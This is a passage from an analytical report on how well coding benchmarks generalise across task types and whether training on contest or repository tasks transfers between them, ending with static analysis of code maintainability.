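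Domains can also differ in subject but share a format. BigCodeBench, the source of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, has 1,140 Python tasks in seven domains, including visualisation, networking and cryptography. Its tasks use 723 different function calls from 139 libraries, according to *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026). BigCodeBench is therefore a broad test of library knowledge, which contests hardly require. But every task asks for a function that matches a description and passes its tests, so a model's difficulty with large codebases would not lower its score in any of the seven domains.

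A shared format can make the coefficient misleadingly high. In the five-domain example, suppose that 1.5 of the model variance of 4 comes from some models handling short prompts particularly well. Every domain uses short prompts, so the calculation can't detect this and still gives 0.89. For tasks in all formats, only 2.5/4.5 of the variance, or 0.56, would generalise. A shared marking method can have the same effect. Gorinova and colleagues argue that grading against a single reference solution penalises equally valid alternatives. If a whole suite is graded this way, adding domains won't remove the problem.

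The number of domains also means little if one of them supplies most of the tasks. According to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), Django supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, and SymPy another 386. The model-by-domain term in the formula should therefore use the sum of w² in place of 1/n_d, where w is each project's share of the tasks. For SWE-bench that sum is about 0.2, so its 12 projects reduce the term about as much as five projects with equal shares would.

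### Six kinds of code completion

DevBench shows how much models' strengths can vary even within one format. Kumarappan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, studied records of more than a billion interactions with code-completion tools to find where the tools struggled. They defined six categories of task and had three older models generate examples, which people then reviewed. The benchmark has 1,800 tasks, 50 for each category in each of six programming languages. A typical task is a program of about 58 lines with about 12 missing, and hidden tests check the code the model fills in.

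One category, code purpose understanding, requires a model to work out rules from the surrounding code. In one task, a program for managing subscriptions already has a helper function that checks whether each status change is allowed and logs it. The model has to write the function that activates a subscription, and it should call the helper instead of changing the status directly. Another category, API usage, tests whether the model can use specialised library functions correctly.

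Kumarappan and colleagues tested nine models in six languages and calculated rank correlations between categories across the 54 combinations of model and language. The correlations averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.16 between API usage and code purpose understanding to 0.74 between code purpose understanding and extending a pattern in existing code. Two principal components explained about 77% of the variation, and three explained about 87%. Because each model appears six times, the 54 results are not independent, and the correlations are less precise than they would be with 54 independent results.

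The published scores allow a rough estimate of the generalisability coefficient. The variance between models is about 62, in squared percentage points. The model-by-domain and residual variances total about 51 for a single category. With 300 tasks in each category, the residual can account for at most about 8 of that 51, so most of it reflects models' real strengths and weaknesses in particular categories. The coefficient is 0.55 for one category and 0.88 for all six. Unlimited tasks in one category would raise the single-category coefficient only to about 0.59.

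Breadth therefore matters about as much in these data as in the invented example. The estimate comes from only nine models, and Kumarappan and colleagues chose the categories to be distinct, which probably increases the variation between them. DevBench also has no contest problems or repository tasks. Still, two kinds of short code completion can have a rank correlation as low as 0.16, so contest problems and repository tasks may not be strongly correlated either.

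### Reversals behind an average

The three best models on DevBench have similar overall scores but very different strengths. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed, and its last column averages the results for Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java and C++.

| Model | Overall | Code purpose | Syntax completion | C# | Other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 37.6 | 51.4 | 33.7 | 45.4 |
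| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3 | 55.5 | 32.4 | 43.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 45.7 | 9.9 | 46.7 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek are almost tied overall, but DeepSeek is about 18 points ahead on code purpose and 19 behind on syntax completion. In one syntax completion task, the rest of the program called a function that didn't exist yet. Only GPT-5.5, of the nine models, finished the function it was working on and then wrote the missing one.

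Claude ranks third across all six languages but first when C# is excluded, so the overall ranking would mislead a team that doesn't use C#. A team that uses only C# would instead be misled by the average of the other five languages.

An average can also hide a fault in the test. Mistral Medium 3.5 passed 0.0% of the C# tasks but between 33% and 45% of the tasks in every other language. Its C# answers had no measurable similarity to the reference answers, yet an AI judge gave them 9.26 out of 10 for relevance and helpfulness. Something probably went wrong when the researchers collected or ran those answers.

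*Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (2024) covered 12 application domains and 15 programming languages, and found that the best models on general coding tasks didn't consistently lead in specific domains. Models often failed because they lacked domain knowledge or misused third-party libraries, and adding such knowledge to the prompt improved performance by about 38%. The models are now old, but the result suggests that some of the variation in models' relative performance across domains comes from missing information, which a good scaffold could supply.

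An average can't show which domains matter to a particular team, so *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* recommends comparing a benchmark's tasks with changes the team has already completed. Task labels are a poor substitute for this comparison. Three of the benchmarks in that study consist mainly of "feature implementation", but one has models add new functions or classes, another has them modify existing functions, and the third removes working code and has them restore it.

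### General and specific abilities

The model-by-domain part treats every departure from a model's average as a disturbance. Latent-variable studies instead try to estimate the abilities behind the scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, but not coding.

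They preferred a bifactor model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a general ability, a separate ability specific to that benchmark, and the difficulty of the question. If this model held for programming, contest scores would predict repository scores only through the general ability. If contest scores correlated with general ability at 0.8 and repository scores did at 0.7, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Training that improved only the contest-specific ability would raise contest scores without changing repository scores.

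Hardy and colleagues found examples of such specific changes. Training models to follow instructions was associated with a large increase in the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark and a decrease in the ability specific to MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. The estimate of the decrease was much less stable than that of the increase. A leaderboard average would combine the gain and the loss into one small change.

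The researchers estimated general ability, allowed for influences such as who had submitted each model, and ranked the models again. The new order had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. But only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A broad average may therefore be good at finding a group of strong models but bad at identifying the best of them.

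It is less clear what the general ability represents. In Hardy and colleagues' results, it rose consistently with model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that used results from the same leaderboard, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was often little more than a stand-in for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, which then produce the scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than an existing method that estimates abilities by principal component analysis of benchmark scores.

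The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since an ability can be real and also increase with model size. But if benchmarks agree mainly because of size, their agreement won't help a company choose between models of similar size. Likewise, agreement that comes from release dates won't help it choose between new models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives each model a separate ability score for each domain, so users see a profile instead of one number. None of these studies measures how much contest ability is specific to contests, because that would require similar data on programming tasks.

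### Making existing software faster

Performance optimisation is probably the kind of engineering most like contest programming. In both, a program must give the right output and run fast, and a better algorithm can make it far faster. The main added difficulty in optimisation is that the program already exists and may be very large.

Chen, Sun and colleagues audited three performance-optimization benchmarks in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026). Each task comes from a change that made a real project faster, and the original developers' patch serves as the reference. The researchers ran every reference patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and checked whether it still met the benchmark's own standard for a valid task.

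| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference patch always faster than the old code | Always met the benchmark's standard | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

SWE-Perf did badly because its improvements are so small that ordinary variation in running time can hide them. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because SWE-Perf checks speed with the projects' existing tests, which may not put much load on the optimised code. Contest organisers can avoid the problem by choosing inputs on which a bad method takes far longer than a good one, as in Backspace. Comparing small speed differences takes more care, even for short programs. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed of their accepted solutions, keeps separate rankings for different hardware and compares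 two models only on problems that both have solved.

GSO and SWE-fficiency also rank systems differently. Eight systems, all with the same scaffold but different models, appear on both leaderboards. The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.45, and 9 of the 28 possible pairs are ordered differently. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

Part of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. GSO counts the share of tasks on which a model's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the model's speedup by the reference's speedup on each task and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives most weight to the lowest ones:

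$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(s_i,\ 0.001)}$$

N is the number of tasks and s_i is the ratio for task i. Suppose a model matches the reference on 497 of the 498 tasks. On the last one, the reference makes the program 1,000 times faster and the model's patch has no effect. That task adds 1,000 to the denominator, so the score is 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. GSO's rule would give 99.8%. For the eight systems, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in SWE-fficiency's score. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to both sets of results, the rank correlation rose to 0.76. Evaluators should check whether a disagreement between domains comes from the scoring rules before treating it as a difference in models' abilities.

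The researchers also found that on 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had remained valid, at least one of ten public systems matched or beat the reference. This count pools the successes of all ten systems, and the leader on GSO's own ranking reached the reference speed on only 41% of GSO's tasks. Each of the other 66 tasks had a correct patch, which made the program faster in all but one case. The best patches typically achieved 85 to 88% of the reference's speedup.

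Contest skill may have helped with many of these. The reference solution used a better algorithm in 31 of the 66 tasks, and the best patch also improved the algorithm in 21 of those. The reference improved the use of memory in 12 tasks, and the best patch did the same in only 3. The groups are small, and GPT-5.5 assigned the labels. In a difficult contest problem, finding the idea is often most of the work. Chen, Sun and colleagues conclude that systems often find a useful idea but don't apply it widely or carefully enough to match the reference.

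The tasks also leave out the start of the job, since they often give the model the slow code or a workload that shows the problem. An engineer more often starts with a complaint that something is slow, then uses measurements from the running system to find the cause and decide whether it is worth fixing. The engineer may also have to decide whether to use more memory to save time. Contests leave out most of this work too, so optimisation benchmarks don't make up for the omission.

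### Contest and engineering tasks in the same suite

A direct test of generalisation would run many current models on both contest and engineering tasks, with the same number of attempts and comparable scaffolds. Sharifloo and colleagues ran a similar test with six models on LiveCodeBench problems and library tasks, and the relative ranking of Claude and Llama reversed between the two. But the library tasks had vague instructions, and none involved a repository.

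*CoCo-Bench* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on several kinds of programming task. Scores for writing code had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores for predicting a program's output, but only 0.36 with scores for modifying existing code. This is weak evidence that writing new code and changing old code are separate skills. Nearly all the scores for modifying code are multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 tasks, and GPT-4 scored 15% on them, half as much as one of the smallest and weakest models. With so few tasks, the correlation would probably have been low even if the two skills were closely related.

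LiveBench is more promising. It combines results into category scores and an overall score, according to Epoch AI's *LiveBench*. Its coding category has drawn largely on contest problems, while a separate agentic coding category has models work on repositories with tools. Early in 2026, AIgazine reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.65 on coding and 63.33 on agentic coding. It would take category scores for many models to tell whether the model was relatively weak at repository work or whether those tasks were harder for all models.

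*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes both contest problems, from the USA Computing Olympiad, and repository tasks, from SWE-bench Verified. A suite like this can be used to estimate how much models' rankings change between the two, provided it tests enough models with comparable scaffolds.

The contest problems also have to be hard enough to separate the models. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs LiveCodeBench on new models because scores are so high. The top three models on its LiveCodeBench leaderboard in September 2026 scored 90.52%, 89.78% and 89.48%. If a suite averaged those scores with results from engineering tasks, almost all the differences between the leading models would come from the engineering tasks.

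## Whether training on one kind of task improves the other

A suite with both contest and engineering tasks can show which models do well on both, but not why. Models differ in many ways, such as size, age and training data, and any of these could raise both scores. A training experiment removes most of these differences. Researchers take one model, give a copy extra training on one kind of task, and test both versions on another kind. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from the extra training.

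Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of contest problems and 30% of a set of repository tasks. After training on other contest problems, it solves 55% and 33%. The contest score rose by 15 points and the repository score by 3, so a fifth of the gain transferred. That share should be large in Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability drives both scores, and close to zero in its "contingent" world. The 3 points might have little to do with contests, because extra training of any kind can teach a model to finish its answers or follow instructions. A careful experiment would therefore train another copy of the model on something else, such as mathematics, and compare the repository scores.

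The training method may also affect whether training on one kind of task improves the other. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely.

### Seven models trained to fix issues

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues at the software company JetBrains compared seven public models with the Qwen model each was built from. Other teams had trained the seven models to fix issues like those in SWE-bench.

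They wrote new tasks based on Django because it supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the training had made the models better at repository work in general, the improvement should appear in the same codebase. Each task concerns one method, a function that belongs to a class:

- **Method generation.** The model sees a file with the method's body missing and writes it from a description.
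- **Method completion.** The model sees the file up to about halfway through the method and writes the rest, without a description.
- **Program repair.** The model sees a file with one broken method and the errors from Django's tests, and has to find and fix the method.

The test set has 359 tasks of each type, and an answer is correct if it passes Django's own tests. The methods have a median length of four lines. The researchers also used 341 LiveCodeBench problems added after October 1, 2024. Each model had one attempt per task, without a scaffold. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from the original teams' reports.

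The table shows the change from the base model in percentage points. In the models' names, 7B and 32B mean 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
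| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

SWE-bench Verified scores rose by 13 to 33 points, while changes in LiveCodeBench scores ranged from −8.5 to +2.1 points. On the four tests other than SWE-bench, scores fell 18 times and rose 10 times. Shibaev and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes, since each model had only one attempt. Apart from SWE-agent-LM-7B, no model's LiveCodeBench score changed by more than ten problems, which could easily be chance. The results don't rule out an effect on contest problems, but any effect was clearly much smaller than the gain on SWE-bench.

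Six of these seven models improved at method generation, by up to 17 tasks out of 359, so the researchers' summary of "no cross-task transfer" is a little too strong for that kind of task.

### Scaffolds and answer formats

The models probably learned partly how to work inside a scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues gave some models the method-generation tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold, where the model had to open the file itself and finish within ten steps. The 32B base model solved 64.1% of the tasks when asked directly but only 8.6% in the scaffold. SWE-agent-LM-32B, the same model after training on issues, solved 66.6% directly and 39.6% in the scaffold. With 75 steps instead of ten, it solved 63.5% in the scaffold.

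The training therefore hardly changed the model's ability to write a Django method, but made it much better at doing so with tools. This could account for much of its 33-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, where the base model scored 7%. Using tools well is valuable in engineering, but it wouldn't help with LiveCodeBench problems that the model has to answer directly.

Training a model for one scaffold can also make it perform worse outside that scaffold. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its answers in tags that the grading program couldn't read, and its method-generation score fell from 52.9% to 5.9%. Across all seven models and the three Django task types, 47.2% of the tasks that a base model passed and its trained version failed were lost to formatting and indentation errors, and the other 52.8% to mistakes in the code itself. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained similarly to the 7B model but mostly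 kept to the required format, so size may affect how well a model separates one way of working from another.

### Training on one Django task at a time

The public models came from different teams with different methods, so the researchers also trained their own. They fine-tuned a 7B and a 32B model separately on 3,180 examples of each Django task type, producing six new models. When splitting the code into training and test sets, they put related classes in the same set so that a model couldn't learn a test answer from a related class.

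| Size and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | **+7.0** | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completion | +2.0 | **+14.5** | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | **+8.9** | −2.6 |
| 7B, generation | **+5.3** | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | **+13.1** | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | **+23.1** | −0.3 |

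Every model improved on the task it was trained on (shown in bold). On the other tasks, scores rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. Format again explains some of the pattern. Completion requires only the second half of a method, and the researchers attribute the 7B completion model's low scores on other tasks to overfitting to that format. Repair and generation both require a whole method, and training on repair improved generation at both model sizes. But training on generation did not improve repair, so a shared format is not enough to make training on one task improve the other.

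JetBrains Research concludes in its summary of the study that current methods of further training produce highly specialised models. The experiments support this for small models trained on narrow data. The researchers used one reasonable training recipe without searching for the best, so a better one might have led to more transfer. They also accept that newer general-purpose models, which improve on many different benchmarks at once, are stronger evidence of real gains in ability.

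### Broader gains in a larger model

In October 2026, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen reported much more transfer in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. Experts wrote all the tasks for Surge AI, where the researchers work, and none came from the benchmarks used for testing.

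| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

This study can't show whether contest skill transfers to engineering, because neither the training nor the tests included a set of contest problems. It does show that gains can spread among engineering tasks. SWE-Marathon tasks require building complete systems over several hours, unlike anything in the training set, and the model's successes rose from one to five. Two of the benchmarks also used scaffolds that the model had not trained with. Each result comes from a single run, but the combined improvement is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

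The reward for a repository task has two parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any test of existing behaviour fails} \\ \dfrac{\text{new checks passed}}{\text{all new checks}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns nothing.

Partial credit matters because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same task and learns only if their rewards differ. If rewards are all-or-nothing and each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that they all get the same reward is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. With partial credit, the model can still learn which of eight failures came closest.

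Before training, many failed attempts on DeepSWE were nearly correct, with the median one passing 86% of the tests of new behaviour. In one task with 20 requirements, the model wrote nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge. It was more likely to implement every requirement, test the behavior the task specified, preserve existing features and find an independent way to check its answer. Their conclusion is plausible, but they based it on selected tasks that only the trained model had solved. They also didn't train another copy with a different reward, which could have shown whether the reward caused these habits.

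Contest training could teach some of the same habits, such as checking one's own work, because contest problems also have hidden tests and no reference solution. But contest problems include no existing code, so training on them can't reward a model for not breaking it.

*CodeMidas* (2026) also reports broad gains from reinforcement learning on tasks derived from source code. Results improved on all five outside benchmarks, including from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench. The DeepSWE gain was larger than the gain on CodeMidas's own validation tasks, where results rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. The training again consisted of engineering tasks, so these results don't isolate the effect of training on contest problems.

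### From fixed steps to agents

Other experiments have tested whether skills learned in one way of doing repository work carry over to another. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with a fixed procedure in which the model finds the relevant files, edits the code and writes tests in separate steps. They trained a 72B model on about 150 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of GitHub issues, code changes and related material. They then trained it on examples of reasoning and applied reinforcement learning to the editing step.

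The model solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it wrote one patch and one test per task, and 60.4% when it could write 40 of each and choose the best patch. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 5,000 records of agents at work, so that it could decide which files to open and when to stop. As an agent, it solved 48.6% with a single attempt per task. They argue that the earlier training had taught it skills such as finding bugs and checking its own work, which made it easier to train as an agent.

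*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Training a model to repair code in a fixed procedure raised its SWE-bench Verified score in that procedure from 41.9% to 44.3%. Its score also rose from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as an agent in a scaffold, but this one-point rise could be due to chance.

SWE-RL, a training method from Wei and colleagues, rewards a model for patches that resemble what human developers wrote. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) says that the method uses the history of changes on GitHub and that its benefits extended to bugs the model hadn't seen. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) says the resulting model also improved on reasoning tasks. This transfer is broader than in Kimi-Dev, but the training was on repository work.

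None of these three experiments isolates the effect of contest training. Contests may have influenced Kimi-Dev indirectly, since it learned from reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, whose own training included contest problems. Training models on one another's answers makes it hard to tell which skills came from which kind of task.

### Contest problems in early reasoning models

OpenAI's early reasoning models improved at contests and repository tasks together. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives these results, with each SWE-bench Verified gain measured from the row above:

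| Model | Codeforces rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 8.1 |
| o1 | 1673 | 8.6 |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 22.8 |

OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with real-world software engineering as well as contests. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that training on contest problems caused the improvement, because OpenAI trained the reasoning models with general reinforcement learning and used far more computing power to train o3 than o1.

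OpenAI had a model, o1-ioi, that could have separated the two. It was made for the 2024 Olympiad by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The extra training alone raised the Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807, and better ways of choosing which programs to submit raised it further to 2214. Comparing o1-ioi with o1 on SWE-bench would have been a nearly ideal experiment, but the paper gives repository results only for the four models in the table.

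The paper suggests how contest practice might help elsewhere. When o3 couldn't easily check an answer, it often wrote a slow, simple program and compared its output with that of its main solution, a strategy nobody had designed for it. Mehta and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their trained model, which once wrote its own compression program to test a decompression program.

Contest skill can also come from more general training. The o3 model scored much higher than the specialised o1-ioi, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI says it did not train its later contest systems specifically for each competition. GPT-5, a general model, solved eleven of the twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. The training data for general models may still include many old contest problems.

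*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores after each stage of training, which separates the causes a little better. During a stage of reinforcement learning on automatically marked mathematics, programming and logic problems, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1534 to 1687 and its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 39.6% to 44.6%. These gains suggest transfer, though contest problems were only part of the mixture. Some of the gain may also have been a recovery, because the model had previously been trained on a small set of conversational examples, which DeepSeek blames for weaker reasoning. An earlier version that skipped those examples had already reached 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

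DeepSeek said that its final model, which had a Codeforces rating of 2029, was not a "huge improvement" over its general model DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks. The company had made little use of repository tasks in reinforcement learning because testing them took so long.

### A separate stage of contest training

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a much cleaner test. Researchers at NVIDIA trained two 8B models and one 14B model in stages and evaluated them after each stage. One stage used only contest-style problems (about 9,800) and gave a reward of 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average change for the three models in percentage points.

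| Stage, in order | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | +10.1 | +3.2 |
| Following instructions | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Contest problems | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| Repository repair | −0.1 | +4.8 |

In the contest stage, the three models' SWE-bench Verified scores changed by +0.8, +1.0 and −0.1 points. To see whether this could be chance, note that each score is an average of four attempts at 500 tasks. For a model that solves a share p of the tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most

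$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{500 \times 4}}$$

For p = 0.33, the standard error is about 1.5 points. For the average of three models, it is about 0.9, which gives a 95% interval from −1.1 to +2.3 points around the average gain of 0.6. The contest stage might therefore have had no effect on repository tasks, or half of the 3.1-point gain on LiveCodeBench might have carried over to them, but a full transfer is unlikely. The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, because each model went through the stage only once.

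The researchers would have needed up to about 17 attempts at each task, instead of four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points in one model.

Repository training improved repository scores much more and hardly changed LiveCodeBench scores. This fits JetBrains's results, although the two studies used different training methods. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning and a fixed procedure, so their result is less likely to come from a model's failure to switch out of an agent's format.

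The stage that raised LiveCodeBench scores the most trained the models to give answers that people preferred, and it included no programming problems. It made the models less repetitive and wordy, which Wang and colleagues think helped them finish their reasoning within the length limit. SWE-bench Verified scores also rose. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore rise together because a model has become better at completing its answers, which is a real improvement but not one in algorithmic skill.

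The experiment has other limits. The models were small, and before the contest stage they had already been trained on contest solutions and 127,000 examples of repository repairs. A model without that preparation might gain more from contest problems, or it might be unable to apply what it had learned to a repository. Because the models followed fixed steps, the results also don't show whether contest training helps an agent that has to plan its own work.

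### How far the benefits of training spread

These studies give some support to both of the scenarios Epoch AI describes. In large models, reinforcement learning on one set of engineering tasks has improved results on many others. Mehta and colleagues also cite earlier work from their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's SWE-bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Contest problems are probably no further from repository work than office tasks are.

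Office tasks, like repository work but unlike most contest problems, require the model to use several tools over many steps. Whether a task's subject seems related to software is therefore a poor guide to whether training on it will transfer. Practice at keeping track of a long job may help more than practice at writing difficult code.

The training method may also explain some of the disagreement. Mehta and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, including one that trained models on the same mathematics problems with both methods. In the JetBrains comparison, DeepSWE-Preview, which learned through reinforcement learning alone, was the only model to improve on all three Django tasks. But it is only one model, and its base model was newer than the others'. Reinforcement learning had little measurable effect on repository tasks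 in NVIDIA's contest stage, so the method doesn't guarantee transfer.

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do. Mehta and colleagues cite research that attributes much of the gain in pass@1 to this effect. A model that learns to check its work on contest problems might then make fewer mistakes in a repository, but only if it already knows how to navigate one. This would help explain why large models, which usually start out knowing more, seem to benefit across a wider range of tasks.

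Developers don't rely on transfer between tasks to keep a model's abilities balanced. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that scores on different groups of benchmarks swung noticeably as training moved from one kind of task to another. Its developers added a stage in which the model learned from earlier versions of itself that were strongest in particular areas. That stage would have been less necessary if gains always spread across tasks.

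The best evidence here suggests that contest training has at most a small benefit for repository work, but it comes from small models that already had a lot of training. A better experiment would train separate copies of a large model on contest problems, repository tasks and mathematics, with equal computing power for each. Testing every copy on both kinds of programming task, with and without a scaffold, would show how much of any improvement was specific to contests. Without such an experiment, there is little reason to expect extra practice on contest problems, such as OpenAI gave o1-ioi, to improve engineering as much as it improves contest scores.

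## Whether code that passes tests is maintainable

The training experiments, like most of the benchmarks before them, counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests. A software team also needs maintainable code, meaning code that people can understand, correct and extend without too much effort.

Suppose two developers at the delivery company, Ana and Ben, each write a route planner. Ana's planner calls the function that the customer website already uses to estimate arrival times, while Ben writes his own version of it. Both functions allow three minutes per stop, so the planners produce the same routes and pass the same tests. A year later, the company decides to allow four minutes. With Ana's design, one edit updates both the website and the drivers' app, but with Ben's, someone has to know that the calculation exists in two places. If they change only one, customers and drivers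 will see different times.

### Static analysis and human review

The most direct way to measure maintainability is to see how much work later changes take, and some researchers do this by having models build on their own earlier code. This method takes many steps, so most studies judge the code as soon as the model has written it, using static analysis or human review.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, looking for features that tend to make it hard to follow, such as long functions, deep nesting and duplicated blocks. One common measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of branches and loops in a function plus one. A solution to Backspace with one loop and one if-statement has a complexity of 3, while a function with 20 branches has a complexity of 21 and is probably much harder to understand and test.

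This kind of analysis takes little computation and gives the same answer every time, so researchers can apply it to thousands of programs. But it measures signs of poor maintainability rather than the extra work that results. Splitting the function with 20 branches into ten small ones with vague names would improve the code's score without making it clearer. A tool might also find nothing wrong with Ben's planner, because his function could be short, tidy and worded differently from the original.

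A human reviewer who knows the project could ask Ben why he didn't use the existing function. But review is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree about what matters. They also reject code for reasons other than maintainability, such as bugs the tests missed.

### Contest code under static analysis

Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, applied static analysis to contest programs. They took 50 problems from contests that the company Codility held between 2011 and 2021, and had each of three models write 64 Python programs per problem, or 9,600 in total. Each program received three scores:

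- **Correctness** is the percentage of tests passed on ordinary and unusual inputs.
- **Efficiency** is the percentage of tests passed on very large inputs, within strict time limits.
- **Quality** is a score out of 100 from CodeScene, a commercial static-analysis tool that considers complexity, duplication, naming and similar features.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
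| Average correctness | 72.2 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Average efficiency | 35.4 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Average quality | 92.3 | 93.2 | 89.2 |
| Correlation of correctness with quality | 0.359 | 0.067 | −0.014 |

Across all the programs, correctness correlated at 0.655 with efficiency but only 0.089 with quality. In a linear fit, correctness would explain less than 1% of the variation in quality.

On the problem letter_cover, every program from all three models passed every test of correctness and efficiency, but their average quality scores were 94 for Claude, 84 for Gemini and 48 for o4-mini-high. All these programs would have counted as equally good in a contest. On even_sums_game, o4-mini-high again passed every test, with an average quality score of 46, while Claude passed only 12% of the correctness tests but scored 88 for quality. Some of that difference in quality may be unavoidable, since a correct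 method can need more branches than a wrong one.

The correlation of 0.089 may understate the link between correctness and quality, because most quality scores were between 80 and 100, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. The same happens among the leading models on a repository benchmark. Correctness scores also fell in a narrow range, except for Claude's, which varied most and had the highest correlation with quality. The true correlation might therefore be closer to Claude's 0.359, but even that would explain only about 13% of the variation in quality.

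CodeScene flagged about two problems per program on average, even though the quality scores were high. The most common, in at least 65% of each model's programs, were functions with several separate chunks of nested logic and functions with too many branches. Meaden and colleagues tried four prompts, but none asked for readable code, so the scores reflect how the models write by default.

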